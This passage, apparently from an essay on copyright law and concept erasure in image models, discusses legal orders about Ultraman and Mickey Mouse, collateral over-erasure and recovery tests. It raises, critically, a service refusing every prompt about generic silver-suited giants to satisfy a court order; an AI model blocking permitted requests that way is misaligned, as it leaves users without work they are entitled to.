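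The table also shows that the law gives little weight to over-erasure. A service could satisfy the Guangzhou order by refusing every prompt related to Ultraman or to any other giant in a silver suit. Only the EU code, which uses the word "proportionate", clearly discourages this. The studios have no reason to protect generic character types that resemble their own characters, and the users who lose access to those types are not parties to the lawsuits. Researchers who measure how erasure affects images of Minnie or ordinary plumbers are therefore running a check that matters to users but that no court in these cases has required.

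Recovery tests can measure how easily a model can be made to generate Mickey Mouse again, but neither they nor the other measures settle whether the model is legally a copy of him. A court would have to decide how easily recoverable he must be for the model's weights to count as a copy.
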